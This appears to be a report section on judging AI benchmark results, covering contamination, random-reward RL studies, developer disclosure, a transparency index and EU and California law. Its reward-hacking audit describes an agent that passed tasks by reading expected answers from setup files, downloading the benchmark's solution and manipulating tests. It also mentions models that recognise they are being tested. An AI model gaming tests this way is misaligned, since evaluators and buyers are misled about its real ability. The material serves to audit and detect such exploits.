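The 2025 problems were harder for every model here, so lower scores on them are not evidence of contamination. The gains from training are more informative. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025, and both were trained from the model that could reproduce a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe FastCuRL as overfitted, but its two gains differ by only 2.9 points, about one standard error.

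MAI-Thinking-1 scored only 2.5 points lower on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2025. Microsoft AI had stopped collecting web pages in September 2025 and web PDFs in December 2025, before the 2026 competition. Since the model did almost as well on the newer problems, memorized answers are unlikely to account for much of its 2025 score.

### When random rewards raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.6 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model and benchmark could therefore report a large gain even if the reward carried no information.

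The result did not generalize well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits each update in GRPO. Suppose clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 never does, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code-style reasoning.

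Wu and colleagues blame contamination. They repeated the training on arithmetic problems made from random numbers and operations, which the model could not have seen before. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds that training with incorrect rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at completing truncated questions from contaminated tests, especially those it had previously answered incorrectly. Llama and OLMo models showed no such change.

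The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, use this argument to explain how random rewards could help even without contamination, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that such gains have appeared in models outside the Qwen family. But strength cannot fully explain the results either. In an experiment described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the outcomes still differed.

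The evidence for contamination in Qwen2.5-Math is strong, but Wu and colleagues go too far in ruling out the other explanations. Their uncontaminated test consists of long calculations, while MATH-500 consists mostly of word problems, so the two differ in more than whether the model could have seen the questions in training. Whichever explanation is right, a team that proposes a new reward should also train with random rewards, use starting models from at least two families, and test on questions written after those models were released.

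### Reward hacking in the reported results

Agents can pass a test by exploiting it, and you can't tell this from the score alone. The Institute of Foundation Models therefore audited the attempts behind K2-Horizon's 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks, and 500 of the 712 attempts passed. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the full transcript of each passing attempt, the task description, the reference solution and the grader's output. It judged whether the agent had solved the task by its own reasoning or exploited something in the environment.

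The judge flagged 24 passes (4.8%) across ten tasks. In eight of these passes, the agent read the expected answer in files used to set up the task. In five, all on one task, it copied a fix from a public software project, and in another five it relied on correct results left in the files it was given. It downloaded the benchmark's own solution in four and manipulated the tests in two. If these passes count as failures, the score falls to 476 out of 712, or 66.9%.

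Some cases were less clear-cut than outright copying. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found the task's solution online, and then carried out the recovery with its help. The agent wrote "Jackpot!" when it found the solution. That word appeared in four of the 500 passing transcripts, and the judge flagged all four.

The corrected score of 66.9% counts every flagged attempt as a failure, but the agent might have passed some of them without the shortcut. In the SWE-bench Pro check described earlier, a leading model had copied the fix on some tasks, and it still solved 68% of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. If the same share of K2-Horizon's flagged passes would have succeeded without the shortcut, its score would be about 69%. The true score could also be below 66.9%, because the judge may have missed some exploits and the Institute reports no human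 check of the judge's verdicts.

The audit also shrinks K2-Horizon's lead over MiniMax M3 on this test from 5.0 points to 1.7, but the Institute did not audit MiniMax M3, whose score might fall too. An evaluator also cannot apply one model's rate to another. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model too weak to find an exploit by chance cannot learn to use it, and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

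### Transfer to new tasks

As with the voting arena, any benchmark stops being an independent test once a developer uses it to make decisions, even if none of its questions enter the training data. The Institute chose K2-Horizon's mixture of pre-training data by predicting its effect on 13 benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500. It later aimed the final round of SFT at weaknesses it had found in evaluations. Both methods are sensible, but they favor whatever the chosen benchmarks measure. To find out whether the model has improved more generally, a developer needs held-out tests that play no part in these decisions.

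Keeping a test private protects it from contamination. Microsoft AI has private olympiad and graduate-level science tests, and it removes their questions from its training data. But outsiders cannot inspect a private test for faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench, and the test can still influence engineers' decisions if they consult it every week. Publishing a sample of the questions is a useful compromise. In AA-Omniscience, 600 of the 6,000 questions are public, so its operator can check whether a model does suspiciously well on them.

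An evaluator can also change a detail that should not matter. The Institute generated 2.3 million coding transcripts for mid-training and, by an oversight, put the project in the same folder every time. The model learned to look there, and kept doing so in evaluations that put the project elsewhere. When the task did not state the location, the model used twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. A benchmark that used the same folder as the training data would not have revealed the problem. The Institute varied the folder in later training data.

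Tests can also use problems that arose in real work. MathErrataBench tests whether models can find mistakes in mathematics papers. The Institute used 200 preprints with 717 mistakes, most of which were identified because the papers' authors later corrected them. Artificially inserted errors can be unnatural, so real ones should better indicate how useful a model would be to a referee. However, the corrected papers are public, and future models may be trained on them.

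Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In the database-recovery attempt, the agent guessed that its task came from a public benchmark and searched for the benchmark. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score may not predict its behavior in ordinary use, so evaluators should also examine a sample of real sessions.

### One gain through all five checks

K2-Horizon's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose 32.4 points, from 37.8% before RL to 46.1% after merging and 70.2% after the final SFT.

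Noise cannot explain a gain of that size. Even if each checkpoint had faced a different random set of 89 tasks and made only one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The 8.3-point gain from RL is less certain because it is barely larger than that rough standard error. A task-by-task comparison, unlike the published totals, could show whether the RL gain is real.

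Every checkpoint used the same harness, Terminus-2, but the SFT data included transcripts from that harness, unlike the mid-training and RL data. Before SFT, the model often had trouble with Terminus-2's persistent terminal session. In 12.9% of attempts at the end of mid-training, it got stuck repeatedly sending commands to interrupt or close a program. SFT taught it to wait, and the released model almost never got stuck this way. Even if all of those attempts had gone from failure to success, they would account for only 13 of the 32 points. Responses that the harness could not read also fell, from 1.49 per attempt to 0.11, but an attempt originally took about 44 turns and the agent could try again after each rejection. Familiarity with the harness therefore explains part of the gain, but probably not most of it.

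Contamination is harder to rule out. The tasks and their solutions are public, and the Institute does not list Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks whose matches it removed in its scan. Nobody has published a test of whether the model can recite the tasks.

Correcting for the reward hacking found in the audit reduces the gain to 29.1 points, assuming none of the passes at the earlier checkpoint were exploits. If some were, the corrected gain would be larger.

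Other tests suggest that the model also improved outside the terminal. Over the same stages, K2-Horizon rose from 11.0% to 34.0% on τ³-Banking and from 59.2% to 72.8% on BrowseComp, which use different tools. The Institute had trained specialists for both kinds of task, though, so neither is a clean test of transfer. The model probably became much better at terminal work, but the gain could be noticeably smaller in another harness. The Institute has released checkpoints from every stage, so anyone with enough computing power can measure the gain by giving the earlier and later checkpoints unpublished terminal tasks in a harness that the SFT data did not include.

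## What developers disclose about targets and tests

Most developers publish much less about post-training than K2-Horizon's developer did, and they spread what they publish across several kinds of documents for different readers.

### Kinds of document

A technical report is a research paper in which a team explains how it built a model. It is usually the best source on rewards and training methods, although the team decides what to leave out. A model card is a shorter summary for people who will use the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says such cards are meant to provide essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. A system card, the format that Anthropic and OpenAI use, mainly reports safety tests, including some run on the model together with its filters. Regulatory documentation is what the law requires the developer to write, and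 much of it goes only to the authorities. A full open release includes the model's parameters, code, training logs and data.

| Document | Post-training data | Rewards and targets | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Types of source, amounts and filters | Often detailed | Usually in an appendix |
| Model card | From one paragraph to a long list of datasets | Little | From nothing to full instructions |
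| System card | A short general summary | Mainly the behavior the developer wants to prevent | Most detailed for safety tests |
| Regulatory documentation | A general summary for the public | For regulators | For regulators |
| Full open release | The data, or code to regenerate it | The training code itself | The evaluation code itself |

These names are only a rough guide to what a document discloses. DeepSeek's model card for V4 is eight pages long and gives no test results, while NVIDIA's card for a much smaller model lists more than a hundred datasets.

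### How much developers publish

| Release | Post-training data | Rewards | Test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Code to regenerate it | Written recipe and training code | Evaluation code |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Amounts, types of source and filters | Detailed recipe with some values missing | Detailed for Microsoft's own runs |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Domains in the technical report, a short paragraph in the card | Methods and formulas in the technical report | In the technical report only |
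| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (card) | Named datasets and the models that wrote them, with many sizes undisclosed | Almost nothing | Instructions for rerunning the tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (card) | Little | Little | Effort levels for at least some tests |

K2-Horizon is the most open of these releases. The Institute of Foundation Models published 380 checkpoints across six models, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of data. All of that data is from pre-training. For mid-training and post-training, the Institute provides the programs that produced the data rather than the data itself. The final round of SFT, on about 330 billion tokens, brought most of the model's gain on terminal work, but anyone who wants to know which examples were responsible has to run the programs again. Language models write many of the examples and sample their words at random, so the new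 data would be similar to the original but not identical.

NVIDIA (2026) goes further on this point in its card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters. The company says it is releasing the final post-training data with the model, although users need approval for the code, mathematics and multilingual parts. For each synthetic dataset, the card names the source material and usually the model that wrote the examples. It gives less information about data that NVIDIA bought. For one set of terminal tasks resembling Terminal-Bench, it provides no details beyond the vendor's name. The list of datasets probably also contains mistakes, since it gives a collection of court opinions as the source of some Stack Overflow questions.

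Another entry names SWE-bench Verified as one of two sources for a training set on choosing between code fixes. NVIDIA also reports a score of 51.6% on that benchmark. The company may have used only parts of the benchmark that wouldn't inflate the score, but the card doesn't specify them. Until NVIDIA does so, buyers should give the score little weight. They can raise this question only because NVIDIA published the list, so a developer that discloses more can look worse than one that discloses nothing.

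DeepSeek (2026) covers post-training data in a few sentences of its V4 model card. According to the card, its research team produces question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may be based on user input with identifying details removed. DeepSeek does not state in the card that it used RL, although its technical report explains the specialists and the distillation that combined them.

Anthropic publishes long system cards but discloses little about training. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the latest card's training summary and earlier ones. The rest of that card covers subjects such as biological risk, reward hacking during training, and signs that the model was reasoning about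 its grader. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers cannot tell what result would have crossed it. Published scores are much less useful when nobody knows in advance how the developer would respond to higher ones.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Only those tests are certain to have played no part in training. OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. The shorter *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, and refers readers to the full card for details.

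Google's model cards sometimes refer to one another for details. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that reasons about physical tasks. The card describes the training data as the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus additional ones for this kind of reasoning, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more detail. It gives only one general phrase about the additional datasets, which distinguish the new model from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

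### Reading a results table

It helps to know first who ran each test. Microsoft AI compares MAI-Thinking-1 with seven other models on eight reasoning and coding tests. It took the other models' scores from their developers' model cards and announcements. It left 21 of the 56 cells for those models blank because the developers had not published a score, and these blanks affect how strong MAI-Thinking-1 looks.

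| Test | Rivals with a score, out of 7 | MAI-Thinking-1's rank |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 2nd of 4 |
| AIME 2026 | 2 | 3rd of 3 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 3 | 3rd of 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 7th of 8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 3 | 3rd of 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 8th of 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5th of 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 6th of 6 |

MAI-Thinking-1's best rank is on a test with four blank scores, and on the two tests with no blanks it ranks seventh and last. Microsoft applied a consistent rule, so the blanks aren't evidence that it hid bad comparisons. But a model with a blank score may still have been tested elsewhere. DeepSeek reports a score of 97.7% for GPT-5.4 on the same HMMT contest, which would have moved MAI-Thinking-1 down to fourth of five.

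A second table covers 14 other tests, in areas including instruction following, safety and health. Few developers publish scores on these, so Microsoft ran the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, with the model at maximum reasoning effort. MAI-Thinking-1 leads on four tests, ties on three and trails on seven. This comparison is fairer than the first, but a developer knows its own model's best settings and has little reason to search for a rival's.

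Readers should then check the test settings. Microsoft reports that its scores are averages of four runs with up to 256K tokens of output, and it describes its harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it ignored the time limits so that the speed of its computers would not affect the score. If other developers enforced those limits, MAI-Thinking-1 came last despite having an advantage, which strengthens the evidence that it is weaker than its rivals on this test. Microsoft does not give the effort settings or harnesses for the rivals in the first table, so readers would have to look them up in each rival's documents.

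Labels and footnotes can change what a score means. NVIDIA labels its IFBench score of 71.9% "loose", so it isn't comparable with a strict score. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a table from Anthropic in which an asterisk marks scores that fell slightly because safeguards had passed some prompts to an older model. Developers also correct what they publish. Two days after release, Anthropic corrected the effort setting given in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. It's therefore worth checking the change log before copying a score into another table.

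Readers can see which tests a developer has dropped by comparing its results table with the one from its previous release. The developer may have a good reason, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If it gives no reason, readers can look for an independent result on the missing test. A change of version, such as from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1, is easier to overlook.

Independent results are also subject to conditions. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, includes an outside evaluation by METR (2026). METR worked without payment and drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The findings date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators did not run their private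 tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. They score each company on 100 indicators, each with a written standard for adequate disclosure. Companies can submit a report and discuss their scores with the researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41, close to the 37 in the first edition, in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

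The scoring in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is strict. One indicator required Google to name the five largest sources of data from its own products and services used to build the model. Google's answer began with a general description of its pre-training dataset and received no point.

Several indicators concern post-training, including whether companies disclose their main sources of human-written, synthetic and user data, and the instructions they give to the people who produce data. Most companies do badly on data. They do better on evaluation because they usually publish results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which is the information that would most help a reader judge contamination.

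The 17-point fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time, giving them 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. The other nine fell by about six points on average, from about 55 in 2024 to about 49. The index also reports revising its indicators and raising the standard for several of them, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

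Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. The new indicators probably don't fully explain such large drops, since Amazon lost only two points. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled information on six companies themselves, with some help from an AI agent. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort companies put into reporting. The 2025 edition, published in December 2025, is the latest on the index's website.

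### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, what data they used and what they designed the model to optimize for. The last requirement is the closest these laws come to covering rewards. Developers have to provide the full documentation only to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version. Most open models are exempt from both duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

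| Rule | What the public sees | What only regulators see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Training methods, optimization targets and test results, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Full safety framework and model report |
| California's frontier AI law | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
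| California's training data law | A summary of the datasets | Nothing further |

The EU's template for public summaries covers post-training as well as pre-training data, but it mainly requires general descriptions and broad size ranges. Readers therefore cannot learn from a summary how many examples were used to train a model to follow instructions. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro models is dated July 2, 2026, more than seven months after Google published the model card. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades such summaries, gave the one for Google's Gemma 4 a C. It found that Google gave general answers where the template requires detail, and that the text differed only minimally from the Gemini summary.

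The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model. The Code also includes a standard documentation form, and many of the form's headings appear in DeepSeek's V4 card, including "model dependencies" and "technical means for model integration". This overlap may explain why the card covers distribution and licensing more fully than training. The Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

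California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of information they removed and why. AB 2013, a separate law that took effect the same day, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including data used for fine-tuning and testing, and to state whether they bought or licensed any of it.

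None of these laws requires developers to publish the harness, effort setting or number of attempts behind an ordinary capability score. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code scored only slightly higher on the index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Buyers who want to know how a developer trained or tested a capability still depend mainly on what the developer chooses to publish.

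### Why developers withhold information

Competition is the most obvious reason developers withhold details. A good reward recipe can take months to find but much less time to copy. When METR assessed AI research inside Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a recipe secret, but not for omitting test settings, since a rival gains almost nothing from learning that a score is the average of four runs at maximum effort.

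IBM's high score suggests that a commercial company can disclose a great deal. The other top-scoring companies also sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for such information. Leading developers have more to lose from publishing their methods, so IBM's example only partly shows what they could disclose. Wan and colleagues do not expect the market alone to make companies more open about subjects such as training data. They suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to reach a high one.

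Developers also cite security, because details of a biology test or a safety filter could help someone who wants to cause harm. One solution is to show the details to an outside evaluator, who publishes only the conclusions. This works only if the evaluator has enough access and controls the final text, so the conditions of METR's evaluation are as important as its findings.

Publishing a test makes it easier to game, which is a reason to keep most of the questions private. A developer can still publish the scoring rules and a sample of the questions.

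Legal risk may be as important as any of these reasons, although developers have little incentive to mention it. A list of datasets could help a copyright holder bring a lawsuit, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one. Legal risk explains silence about training data better than silence about rewards or test settings, which a developer could describe without naming any texts.

### A checklist, applied to MAI-Thinking-1

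Most of these questions have short answers, and a developer could address nearly all of them on one page.

| Question | Answer for MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|
| Which capabilities did the developer train? | Named for each of the three specialists |
| Where did the post-training data come from? | Types of source, amounts and filters, but not the data itself |
| What earned a reward, and who or what judged it? | Mostly explained, but the values for honest and dishonest answers are missing |
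| What did each stage of training add? | Some training curves, but no specialist scores to compare with the combined model |
| Who ran each test? | Clear in both tables |
| Which effort setting, token limit and harness? | Given for Microsoft's runs, but not for the rivals' published scores |
| How many runs, and what margin of error? | Four runs, with margins for the human comparison but not for the benchmark tables |
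| How did the developer look for contamination? | Three filters, and a competition held after its web crawls ended |
| Did anyone check for reward hacking? | Yes, in training rollouts, with three shortcuts described |
| Which results are missing? | 21 rival scores, and any measure of how often the model declines to answer or how it ranks conflicting instructions |
| Has anyone outside the company tested it? | Outside raters compared its responses, and outside testers probed its safety |

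MAI-Thinking-1 does better on this list than most closed models would. A buyer considering it for customer service would want to ask Microsoft how often the model declines to answer and how well it follows a system prompt when a user contradicts it. Microsoft could answer both questions without revealing any training data, and the buyer could check the answers in a few days with their own prompts.
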